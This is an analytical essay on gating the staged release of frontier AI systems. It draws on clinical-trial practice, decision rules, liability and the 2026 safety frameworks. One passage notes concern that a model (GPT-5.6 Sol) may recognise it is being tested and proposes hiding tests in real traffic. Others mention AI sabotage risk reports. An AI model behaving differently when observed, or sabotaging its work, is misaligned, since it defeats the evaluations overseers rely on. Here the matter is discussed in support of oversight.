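Users' dependence on a system can be a bigger obstacle to withdrawing access than the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning. A hospital that has rebuilt its scheduling around an AI system can't lose that system overnight without harming patients. The developer should therefore tell first-stage users that access may end, and require those that provide critical services to keep a working alternative.

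The developer should also rehearse withdrawing access. It could cut off a few consenting users without notice, measure how long that takes, check whether they can still reach the system through old passwords or partner services, and ask them what stopped working. If a rehearsal fails, the developer shouldn't widen access, however good the incident record is, because the ability to withdraw access was what justified moving to the next stage.

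### A template for a gate

A specific person or group should also be responsible for the decision. In medical trials, this is often an independent monitoring board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the company's board oversees the process. People who gain from widening access shouldn't decide whether an event counts as an incident, because reclassifying a single event can change the result.

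The template below uses the running example with a 30% weight on H. The 91% in the template is the lowest detection rate at which tolerating one incident gives a better average result than tolerating none.

| Item | What to write down | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The event to count, who confirms it, and which users and version of the system it covers | Confirmed incidents among a random 10% of users, with the system and its filters unchanged |
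| Threshold | The results that widen, hold or withdraw access | Widen after 0 or 1 incidents, withdraw at the second, hold if the detection rate or rollback is untested |
| Duration | The length of the stage, any early looks, and the time allowed for late reports | 13 weeks with no early widening, plus a waiting period if incidents usually surface late |
| Detection rate | The measured share of incidents that monitoring catches, and how the threshold changes if it is lower | At least 91%. Below that, widen only after 0 observed incidents. Below 28%, don't use this gate |
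| Decider | A named person or committee, a deputy, and a deadline | A safety committee with no sales targets, within two days of the stage ending and immediately after a second incident |
| Action on failure | What ends, how fast, who tells the users, and what would justify another attempt | Access ends for all first-stage users within an hour, by a method rehearsed beforehand. A new attempt needs changed safeguards and a new first stage |

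## What medical decision-making offers and where the comparison fails

Doctors and drug regulators have been widening access to risky products in steps for decades, and some parts of the gate in the running example come from clinical trials. How much more a developer can borrow depends on the kind of harm. Bad advice from an AI system resembles a side effect because it harms the user. The comparison is weaker when a criminal uses the system to break into a hospital, because the people harmed are not the ones using it.

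### How medicine widens access

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug tests it on animals and then runs three phases of trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) gives the usual sizes of these trials.

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | What researchers want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
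| 1 | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers | About 1 year | How the drug acts and which doses are safe |
| 2 | Several hundred patients | About 2 years | Whether it seems to work, and its short-term side effects |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | About 3 years | Whether further evidence confirms its effects and safety |

Researchers use each phase of a clinical trial to answer a different question, whereas a developer that expands a system's release from a tenth of its users to half is mostly asking the same question with more people.

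Every trial gives some patients a treatment that may turn out to be worse. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that this is acceptable under "clinical equipoise", when experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better. He contrasted it with "theoretical equipoise", an exact balance of evidence that the next result would tip. In the running example, theoretical equipoise would require a weight of exactly 21% on H, while clinical equipoise would require only that competent advisers disagree about whether the weight is above or below 21%. Many release decisions probably meet the clinical standard. But Freedman's argument depends on each patient getting a treatment that some experts would have recommended for that patient. It doesn't extend to a hospital that a release exposes to attackers, because no expert recommends that exposure for the hospital's benefit.

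During many clinical trials, the researchers don't know who is getting which treatment. An independent data monitoring board sees the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping. In 2002, such a board recommended ending a trial of combined hormone therapy in about 16,600 American women three years early, after breast cancer cases crossed a limit set in advance. A developer could copy this separation by withholding the running incident count from the people planning the launch.

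Regulators can also approve a drug conditionally, on early evidence such as shrinking tumours, and require the company to confirm the benefit later. *Adaptive licensing* (2012) describes an approach that would extend this into repeated rounds of data gathering and review. After approval, the FDA relies heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily, so, like an AI developer, it misses some incidents. When Manski wrote his paper, the FDA couldn't make a company run new trials of an approved drug, but Congress gave it some power to do so that year.

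### TGN1412 and RotaShield

In March 2006, doctors at a London research unit gave the antibody TGN1412 to people for the first time. Six volunteers received the drug, at one five-hundredth of the dose monkeys had tolerated, and two received a placebo. The doctors dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, and within 90 minutes all six on the drug were having a severe immune reaction. They survived, but had multiple organ failure.

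In the TGN1412 trial, doctors had dosed nearly all the volunteers by the time the first ones fell ill. An expert group appointed by the British government recommended that, for such drugs, doctors wait long enough between volunteers to see a reaction, and European guidelines soon included the same recommendation. With that rule, TGN1412 would probably have injured one person instead of six.

An AI developer with ten partners could likewise admit them one at a time if it expects serious misuse to appear within days. Staggering access is much less useful against harms that take months to discover. Staggering also wouldn't have corrected the original mistake. The monkeys lacked the drug's target on the immune cells that caused the reaction, so repeating the animal tests would not have revealed the danger.

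The trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, were too small to establish a rare harm. Before its American approval in 1998, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials and 1 of 4,633 others developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself. Even if the vaccine had no effect on that risk, chance alone would have put at least five of the six cases in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. Reports from doctors led health officials to suspend its use in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

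At that rate, researchers could expect only one extra case among 10,000 vaccinated infants. The companies behind two replacement vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq, therefore each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants and vaccinated about half of them. That is close to the number given by the rule of three, since finding no cases among 30,000 vaccinated infants would put the upper bound on the risk at 1 in 10,000. Neither trial found an increase in intussusception. Later surveillance of far more children found a smaller risk, between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000, but regulators kept both vaccines in use because they prevent much more illness than they cause.

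A developer should size a stage in the same way, starting from the rarest harm that would change its decision. If it can't run a stage that large, it should say that the stage won't test for that harm.

Withdrawing RotaShield also had a downside. Rotavirus was killing roughly half a million children a year, nearly all of them in poor countries, while American children rarely died of it. The vaccine's risk of 1 in 10,000 could have been worth taking where the disease was deadly, and the replacements didn't arrive until the mid-2000s. A developer or regulator may similarly need different deployment gates for an AI system in places where its benefits differ greatly.

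### Significance tests and partial approval

To get a drug approved, a company normally has to show a statistically significant advantage over a placebo or an existing treatment. Manski and Tetenov think such tests are a poor way to choose treatments. The theory behind the tests does not justify the usual error rates, which allow a higher chance of missing a better treatment than of adopting a worse one. Restating their case, Manski explains that the tests also don't account for how much patients lose from each mistake, and that the standard theory covers only two treatments, although doctors often choose among more.

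Error rates of 5% for wrong approvals and 20% for wrong refusals balance the expected losses only if a wrong approval does four times as much damage as a wrong refusal. If full release in the running example brought 35 units of benefit instead of 10, a wrong refusal would lose 33 units and a wrong approval 5, so the usual error rates would guard more strictly against the smaller loss. A developer also has several options between withholding and full release, and a single test can't rank them.

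Manski proposes instead that use of a drug grow with the evidence. At each point, the regulator works out the best and worst results the evidence still allows, then sets the share of patients who get the new drug by minimax regret, the rule used to calculate the developer's 21% release. Manski illustrates how the share changes over time with a disease whose patients live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years under the old treatment and would live for 4.3 under the new drug. At the start, the regulator knows only that the drug could add up to 1.5 years or take away up to 3.5, so the first share is 1.5/5, or 30%.

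| Years since the drug appeared | Possible average survival with the drug, in years | Share of new patients who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

In the first year, 10% of patients on the new drug die, compared with 20% on the old one, yet the share of patients given the new drug falls slightly. It falls because the deaths rule out a perfect result, while the regulator still cannot rule out that the survivors will die in the second year. Under this rule, the regulator does not assume that a good first year predicts a good second one. This makes the rule slower than Bayes' rule, but it may suit an AI system whose late harms could be unlike its early ones.

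The FDA couldn't allocate patients this way, so Manski proposes something more practical. Companies would run longer final trials that measure what patients care about, such as heart attacks instead of cholesterol. In a shorter paper with the same title, Manski (2009) suggests that such trials could limit problems like those caused by Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes. During the trials, the FDA would grant temporary licences that cap how much a company may sell, and would revise the cap as results arrive, perhaps once a year. Under the present system, a drug goes from use by a small number of trial patients to use by either everyone or nobody. If the FDA wrongly refuses a drug, the refusal tends to be permanent, because nobody takes the drug or collects further data on it once it is refused.

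The blog Healthcare Economist objects that it is hard to justify limiting a beneficial drug, or selling a harmful one at all. This is not a strong objection, because the caps are meant for the period when the regulator doesn't know whether the drug is beneficial or harmful. The blog's practical points are better. Longer trials cost more, and insurers might not pay for a drug until it has full approval. Similarly, a hospital might not reorganise its work around an AI system if a regulator could cut its access next year, so a capped release may deliver proportionally less benefit than a full one.

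Others may object that partial approval treats equal patients unequally. Manski replies that all patients have the same chance beforehand, as in jury selection, and that his scheme splits them between treatments only when the evidence doesn't show which is better, which is also when medical ethics permits a randomised trial. He concedes that sales under a cap would not be random, and so would be less informative than a trial. He leaves open how his scheme would affect the invention of new drugs.

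An AI developer could apply such caps more easily than the FDA, because it can count every request to its servers. But Manski assumes that each new group of patients responds to the drug like the last, and the corresponding assumption about AI users fails when attackers learn from one another.

### Unclear diagnoses and unclear treatments

*Treatment decisions under ambiguity* (Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2013) finds that ambiguity aversion makes a doctor more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous, but less inclined when the treatment's effect is ambiguous. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) explains that this is because treatment narrows the range of possible expected results when the probability of illness is unknown, but widens it when the treatment's failure rate is unknown.

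The invented scores below illustrate both cases. In the first, the doctor gives the higher probability of disease a weight of 20%. In the second, the two failure rates have equal weights.

| What is ambiguous | Option | Score at 10% | Score at 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease | Don't treat | 93 | 65 | 87.4 |
| | Treat | 88 | 80 | 86.4 |
| Probability that treatment fails | Don't treat | 60 | 60 | 60 |
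| | Treat | 83 | 55 | 69 |

A doctor who goes by the averages would treat only the second patient. A doctor using maxmin would treat only the first. (A companion note, *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, confirms that the result of Berger and colleagues holds under maxmin and two related rules.)

The dispute between L and H resembles ambiguity about a treatment's effects. Nobody knows how much harm release would do, while withholding gives a certain 0, so ambiguity aversion favours withholding. Uncertainty about D, the harm that happens if nobody gets access, is more like ambiguity about a diagnosis, so aversion could favour a wider release in that case.

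Real decisions usually involve uncertainty about both the risk of not treating and the effects of treatment. With Claude Mythos Preview, the treatment was early access for defenders. Nobody knew how soon attackers would have a similar tool anyway, which was a reason to grant access, or how well the partners would protect the model, which was a reason not to. If a developer knows how much a filter will hinder users but not how dangerous the unfiltered system is, the filter is the treatment, and aversion to uncertainty favours adding it.

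*Decision Thresholds* also considers a doctor who can run a test first. When the treatment's effect is ambiguous, a doctor who is more averse to ambiguity switches sooner from immediate treatment to testing, but also switches sooner from testing to no treatment, so aversion doesn't reliably lead to more testing. The paper cites the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who argues that public regulators should not let their anxiety about uncertainty affect whether they approve treatments.

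### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison first fails on informed consent. Trial participants can weigh the risks and refuse, but people cannot refuse the risk that an attacker will use an AI system to shut down their hospital. Even users often don't get a choice. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) describes how Facebook changed the news feeds of over 600,000 people in 2012 without telling them. Asking users to opt in would help, though it would make the sample less representative and would not protect third parties.

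Ethics review can still apply to AI releases in a different form. American researchers may sometimes test emergency treatments on patients too ill to consent, provided they first consult the communities involved and publish their plans. A developer could consult hospitals and utilities in the same way before a release that might expose them to attack. Vaccination is a closer comparison than individual treatment. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can spread to people who never took it and, very rarely, paralyse them, so health authorities have had to decide whether to accept that risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

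The sample sizes in drug trials assume that one patient's side effect says little about the next patient's. AI harms are often correlated, because a trick that works on one copy of a system works on the others too. Researchers who randomise whole villages or clinics correct for correlation with

effective number of people = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of people, m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between two people in the same group. With 30,000 users in organisations of 1,000 each and a ρ of 0.05, the effective number is only about 590. A developer can use this correction when failures cluster within organisations. If a single discovery could affect every organisation at once, more users won't help much, and the developer has to plan for an outbreak, with fast detection and a way to shut access off.

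Adversaries who adapt can also make old trial results obsolete. Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on its chatbot Tay before launching it in 2016. Gupta and colleagues recount that the company took Tay offline within 24 hours, after people exploited a weakness the tests had missed. The nearest medical parallel is antibiotic resistance, which health authorities track and manage by holding some drugs in reserve. But attackers, unlike bacteria, can read about a filter and deliberately try a new approach the same day. AI deployment therefore has to rely more on continuous surveillance, and less on completed trials, than medicine does.

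Blinding keeps patients' and doctors' expectations from affecting a trial's results. It doesn't help if an AI system recognises that it is being tested, a concern METR had about GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer would have to hide the test from the system, for example by mixing test requests into ordinary traffic, and compare its behaviour with records of real use. Medicine has little experience with this problem because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

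A drug stays the same molecule throughout six years of trials, while a developer may update an AI system every month. Flu vaccines are a better comparison, because American manufacturers change the strains each year without repeating large trials. They can do this because the manufacturing process stays the same. The FDA also lets makers of AI medical devices get some planned changes approved in advance. A developer could similarly agree with a regulator, before releasing updates, on which ones need a new stage.

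The idea of finding a safe dose also applies poorly to AI deployment, because a small release can do most of the harm, as the example of the criminal groups showed. Even in medicine, evidence about dosage is limited. Manski points out that final-phase trials rarely compare doses, and that companies often don't publish the small early trials that do. Infectious disease is again a closer comparison, since an outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. A little more exposure can make a great difference above that threshold and none below it.

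Drug trials also compare patients who get a drug with patients who don't. A developer that admits applicants by lottery can use the rejected ones as a control group to measure benefits and harm to users. It can't do this for cyberattacks, because attackers can use the system against organisations without access too. Vaccine researchers handle a similar spillover by comparing whole areas. In the Gambia in the late 1980s, they introduced a hepatitis B vaccine one area after another, so they could compare vaccinated areas with those still waiting. That could work for AI harms that stay local, such as effects on schools, but not for online attacks that cross borders.

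Finally, RotaShield's maker could stop supplying the vaccine, but nobody can recall published weights. A better comparison for weights is dual-use biology, research that could help both to prevent and to cause disease. In December 2011, American biosecurity advisers asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. They later accepted revised versions, which the journals published in 2012. Surveillance after publication couldn't have undone a mistake, so the advisers had to assess the risks beforehand. Developers of open-weight models likewise have to assess the risks before release.

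### An FDA for AI

Some researchers want governments to approve advanced AI systems before release, as the FDA does with drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argues for FDA-style oversight of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. *Certified Safe* (2024) also advocates approval regulation for the most advanced models. The main attraction is that companies have to produce evidence before they can sell anything. Noema's essay *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI companies have already broken voluntary commitments.

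Critics reply that the FDA is too cautious. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that officials get the blame when an approved drug causes harm, but not when people die waiting for a good one. It also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to develop with an AI model's commercial life of 10 to 15 months. The first argument is sound and is a reason to make regulators report the harm caused by delay. The second overstates the difference, because the 10 to 15 years include discovering the drug. In 2020, the FDA authorised a covid vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, following a trial with around 44,000 people. A process that long would still take up most of a model's commercial life.

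The AI Now Institute (2024) takes a position between the two. It thinks the FDA's approach works best for specific applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for its purpose. For foundation models, regulators may not be able to identify all harms in advance, and the institute suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle systemic risk. This is sensible because AI harms can be correlated, and bank regulators also worry about one failure spreading to many institutions. The institute would still require developers to document their foundation models and training data, because companies that build applications need this information for their own tests.

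Approval doesn't guarantee good evidence. The FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe*. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of 130 such devices, which found that 93 had not been evaluated at more than one site. A device that works in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients.

An approval regime would also take time to build. From 1906, the FDA could act only against false labelling. It gained the power to block unsafe drugs in 1938 and began to require proof that drugs work in 1962. *Certified Safe* accepts that much has to be in place before approval regulation can work for frontier models, and its first three recommendations are urgent steps for anyone who wants such a regime within a few years.

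## Dividing the decision between developers and regulators

A regulator's power to refuse a release matters only if the regulator would sometimes choose differently from the developer. Their choices can differ even when they agree on the model set and every weight, because neither receives all the benefit and bears all the harm.

### Same harm models, different stakes

Suppose the developer in the running example keeps all 10 units of benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm, while hospitals and other victims bear the rest. Full release is then worth 10 − 0.25 × 2 = +9.5 units to the developer if L is true and 10 − 0.25 × 40 = 0 if H is true. Withholding is worth 0 either way, so full release is never the worse option for the developer. Under maxmin, every share of access is now equally good, while expected utility and minimax regret both favour full release unless the developer is certain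 of H. None of the three rules gives this developer a reason to restrict access, so debating which one to use would achieve little.

| Share of the harm that the developer bears | Full release if L is true | Full release if H is true | Developer gains on average if its weight on H is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +8 | −30 | 21% |
| 75% | +8.5 | −20 | 30% |
| 50% | +9 | −10 | 47% |
| 25% | +9.5 | 0 | 100% |

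Developers rarely capture all the benefit either, since customers usually get more from a product than they pay for it. A developer that kept half the benefit and bore a quarter of the harm would gain 4.5 or lose 5, so its limit would be 47%. A developer is too willing to release whenever its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit.

Competition has a similar effect. If withholding the system would send 10 units' worth of business to a rival, even a developer that bore all the harm would release it at any weight below 47%, the same threshold as if it bore only half. But the rival gains what the developer loses, so a regulator acting for the public shouldn't count those 10 units as a loss.

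Anthropic gives competition as its reason for loosening its own rules. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. This may be right, but every leading developer can say it about the others, and Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei wrote.

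Developers sometimes hold back on their own. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which suggests that a longer delay could leave a developer far behind its competitors.

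Regulators have the opposite problem because they get more blame for harm they allowed than for benefit they blocked, as the FDA's critics complain. If the public blames a regulator for every incident but credits it with only a fifth of the benefit, full release is worth 2 − 2 = 0 to the regulator under L and 2 − 40 = −38 under H, so it never looks better than withholding.

Lehner and Yeo (2025) analyse this kind of blame in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, starting with the self-driving taxis that Cruise ran in San Francisco. In September 2023, a study found that the taxis had caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers offering a similar service. About a week later, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's licence, although the accident barely changed the statistics.

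Lehner and Yeo attribute such reactions to how easily people notice each kind of outcome. In their invented example of a clinic that uses AI to look for cancer, reviewers notice 80% of the cases in which the AI led doctors to miss a cancer, but only 1% of the cases in which it led them to find one. The AI raises the expected value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40, but subtracting the expected penalty from blame leaves the clinic with 0.15, so it would do better without the AI.

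The regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the accident, so this is only partly a case of misplaced blame. The episode shows that blame can hurt developers too, since Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up on self-driving taxis. Developers may therefore be too cautious about harms that make headlines and not cautious enough about harms that nobody traces back to them.

### Reports and evaluators

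Regulators depend on developers for most of their evidence, and a developer can mislead them without saying anything false. Suppose that each team a developer hires has an 80% chance of producing a low harm estimate if L is true and a 20% chance if H is true. A regulator that starts with a weight of 30% on H and sees one low estimate should lower the weight to about 10% and approve full release. But if the developer hired five teams and showed only the most favourable result, there would be a 67% chance of it having a low estimate to show even if H were true. The regulator should then lower the weight only to about 22% and refuse full release.

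Developers should have to report the whole model set, including every estimate they commissioned. They should also have to register evaluations before running them, as medical researchers register trials, because otherwise nobody else would know about the four discarded estimates.

Even under a reporting duty, the developer writes the report. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi values the risk reports that leading developers already publish, but doubts that anyone can specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law separate from its main policy. Anthropic says it did this to keep the main policy focused on the most severe risks. A regulator should still insist on seeing the document that the company's managers actually use to decide on a release.

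Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, so they could find what a report leaves out. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment, but thezvi says the companies have not delivered fully employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also need permission to tell the regulator what they find, and a company shouldn't be able to replace evaluators it dislikes. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's shareholders, has had the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. That is better than leaving the choice to managers, but a regulator would be more independent.

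### Liability

Liability changes the incentive directly by making the developer pay for the harm. If the developer paid for all of it, its limit on the weight on H would return to 21%. But victims first have to discover that an AI system played a part, then prove it. If they succeed a quarter of the time, the developer again faces payoffs of +9.5 or 0. Courts could compensate by multiplying damages by four, but they would need to know how often victims succeed, which is hard to measure.

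A company also can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the 40 units of expected harm under H come from a 4% chance each quarter of a disaster that costs 1,000 units, and the developer has only 200 units. Its expected payment is 8 units, so even if it were certain of H, it would gain 2 units on average from full release while society lost 30. Compulsory insurance would help if the cover were large enough, but the insurer would still have to choose between a premium based on L and one twenty times as high based on H, so the conflict between estimates would remain.

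The developer's incentives also depend on the legal standard. Amodei wants AI companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. A developer that took reasonable care would pay for none of the incidents, so its result would be +10 under both models. This standard gives the developer a good reason to install filters but little reason to admit fewer users, unless a court finds that the size of the release was careless. Strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, would affect both choices. It could also deter useful releases if the company had to pay for all the harm but captured only part of the benefit.

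Amodei adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Both points seem right, because a regulator can't anticipate every failure and a lawsuit comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Who holds the gate, and who has to prove what

A developer that promises to follow a gate can later change the promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unilateral commitment. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is a much weaker assurance. By 8 July, it had revised the policy four times. A company should be able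 to correct a bad policy, but not to relax a gate during a stage.

The regulator could hold a deposit that the developer loses if it ignores the gate. In the running example, two incidents in the first stage raise the weight on H to 79%. A developer that bears 25% of the harm still expects to gain about 2 units per quarter by releasing in full, so the deposit has to exceed that amount for each quarter the developer ignores the gate. The regulator also needs an independent person to confirm the incident count.

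The burden of proof can depend on how easily the developer could undo the release. Suppose that waiting a quarter would reveal whether L or H is true. A hosted release that the developer can end after a quarter is worth making immediately if the weight on H is below 21%. For published model weights, the limit is 12% if people will use them for two quarters and about 3% if they will use them for two years. The limit falls because a mistake lasts longer, while waiting still forgoes only one quarter of benefit.

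A regulator could allow a small hosted stage by default, with a fixed time in which to object, but require approval before anyone publishes the model's weights. This arrangement is weak because developers will describe their releases as reversible, so they should have to prove it by rehearsing a withdrawal.

### Acting on an interested party's recommendation

Even with these remedies, the regulator will often have to base its decision on a recommendation from a company that wants approval. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, show when this is safe. In their setting, an analyst recommends an action and attaches a certificate, which is an upper bound R on the loss from that action. The analyst's method must produce a correct bound with probability at least 1 − α, whichever possible model is true. The decision-maker can follow the recommendation or choose a safe default with a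 known loss C. All losses lie between 0 and 1.

Andrews and Chen prove that a decision-maker who follows the recommendation only when R is no greater than C has

expected loss ≤ C + α(1 − C)

If the certificate is correct, the loss is at most C whichever option the decision-maker takes. The certificate is wrong with probability at most α, and in that case the loss is at most 1.

In the running example, let the loss scale run from 0, a gain of 8 units, to 1, a loss of 30 units. Withholding has a scaled loss of 8/38, or about 0.21. If the developer guarantees with 95% confidence that full release is no worse than withholding, a regulator that accepts the guarantee risks an average loss of at most 1.5 units, which is 5% of 30. At 99% confidence, the limit is 0.3 units.

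The developer doesn't have to share the regulator's goals or even be good at data analysis. If it is incompetent but honest about its uncertainty, its bound will be loose and the regulator will decline. But the developer must make its guarantee credible. Andrews and Chen suggest that the analyst, here the developer, could sell insurance that pays 1 unit whenever the true loss exceeds the bound, for a premium of α. If the guarantee is valid, the developer doesn't lose money on average. A developer that refused to sell this insurance at 20 to 1 would cast doubt on its own 95% guarantee.

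A certificate is hard to obtain in the running example. To show with 95% confidence that full release would cause no more than 10 incidents a quarter, the developer needs three incident-free quarters at a tenth of full access. Even if L is true, the developer has only a 55% chance of achieving this, so a regulator that relied only on certificates would often delay a useful system.

The guarantee also covers only the models the analyst considered. If nobody knows how skilled real attackers are, a valid bound has to allow for the most skilled ones, and more runs of the old tests won't lower the bound. Selective reporting breaks the guarantee too. A developer that prepares five independent 95% certificates has up to a 23% chance that at least one is wrong, and it will be tempted to submit the most favourable one. The regulator's possible average loss then rises from 1.5 units to almost 7.

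Another of their results supports reporting the whole confidence set, the range of models that are plausible given the data. For any certified recommendation, applying maxmin to some confidence set does at least as well. If the developer reports the set along with its recommendation, the regulator can work out a certificate for its own measure of harm and benefit. Maxmin is also less extreme when applied to a confidence set, because a distant worst case drops out of the set as evidence accumulates.

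### What current rules require when estimates conflict

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy treats doubt differently for different harms. For known chemical and biological weapons, the trigger is a system's ability to give significant help to people who have basic technical training. For sabotage by AI systems that pursue their own goals, the trigger is that serious sabotage is plausible, so a developer that can't rule it out has to act.

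The policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A developer that can't rule out H can't make that argument, so doubt counts against release. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It thinks that keeping people safe from new kinds of biological weapon would probably require security strong enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers. In its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more uses.

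Anthropic judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide this. AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says the company had hoped that clear thresholds would lead the whole industry to act together, but was disappointed to find itself in a "zone of ambiguity". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying only on such judgements, it had already committed, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than that one. This was a good response because Anthropic could judge whether a new model was clearly more capable even when it couldn't judge whether the model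 had crossed the threshold.

The table compares Anthropic's policy with other frameworks and laws. It uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| Rule | Threshold | Who judges it | When nobody can rule out that a system has crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Capabilities such as significant help with weapons | Anthropic, with outside review of some risk reports | Plausible sabotage triggers action, but other thresholds have no general rule |
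| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "High" capability, which amplifies existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", which creates new ones | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | OpenAI may apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Critical capability levels" for each type of risk | Google's own governance bodies | Early-warning tests should raise an alarm before a model reaches the level |
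| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Tiers of risk that each provider defines | The provider, under supervision by the European Commission | The provider must include a safety margin for uncertainty |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No published limit on harm | Nobody has to make a judgement | No rule |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The developer, under a framework that it writes and publishes | No rule, but false or misleading statements about the risk are illegal |
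| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | The developer | No rule |

Under most of these rules, a developer that couldn't choose between L and H could still release its system in full. In California, it would have to publish and follow a framework, but it could write one that allowed the release. Violations carry a penalty of at most $1 million, which is small compared with the income from a leading model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law relies on disclosure, as California's does. GovAI traces both laws and part of the EU's back to the developers' own frameworks, which helps explain why they leave so much to the developer.

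The EU's code goes furthest. A provider that signs it agrees to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. The provider still sets the tiers and the margin, but under the EU's AI Act the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

The American order of June 2026 is much weaker. NDTV Profit reports that it gave the administration and the companies 60 days to agree on a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order describes when officials may examine a model but not what they should conclude if the estimates conflict. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory. OpenAI, by contrast, argued that having the government approve early users, as it did for GPT-5.6, should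 not become normal because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

Nearly all these rules use capability thresholds, which describe what a system can do. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared these with risk thresholds, which state how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to define a risk threshold first, use it to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

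Their advice is sound, but the conflict can return, as the running example shows. If the risk threshold is 10 incidents a quarter and the developer expects 400 attempts, the matching capability threshold is a 2.5% success rate against the safeguards. Ordinary testers got through 0.5% of the time and specialists 10%, so the system passes or fails depending on who runs the test. A capability threshold should therefore specify the testers' skill, tools and time. The regulator should choose these, because the choice can implicitly settle the dispute between L and H.

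### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for American legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises them. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would be compulsory. The other two principles would limit how fast AI systems improve their successors and how fast the industry's capabilities advance.

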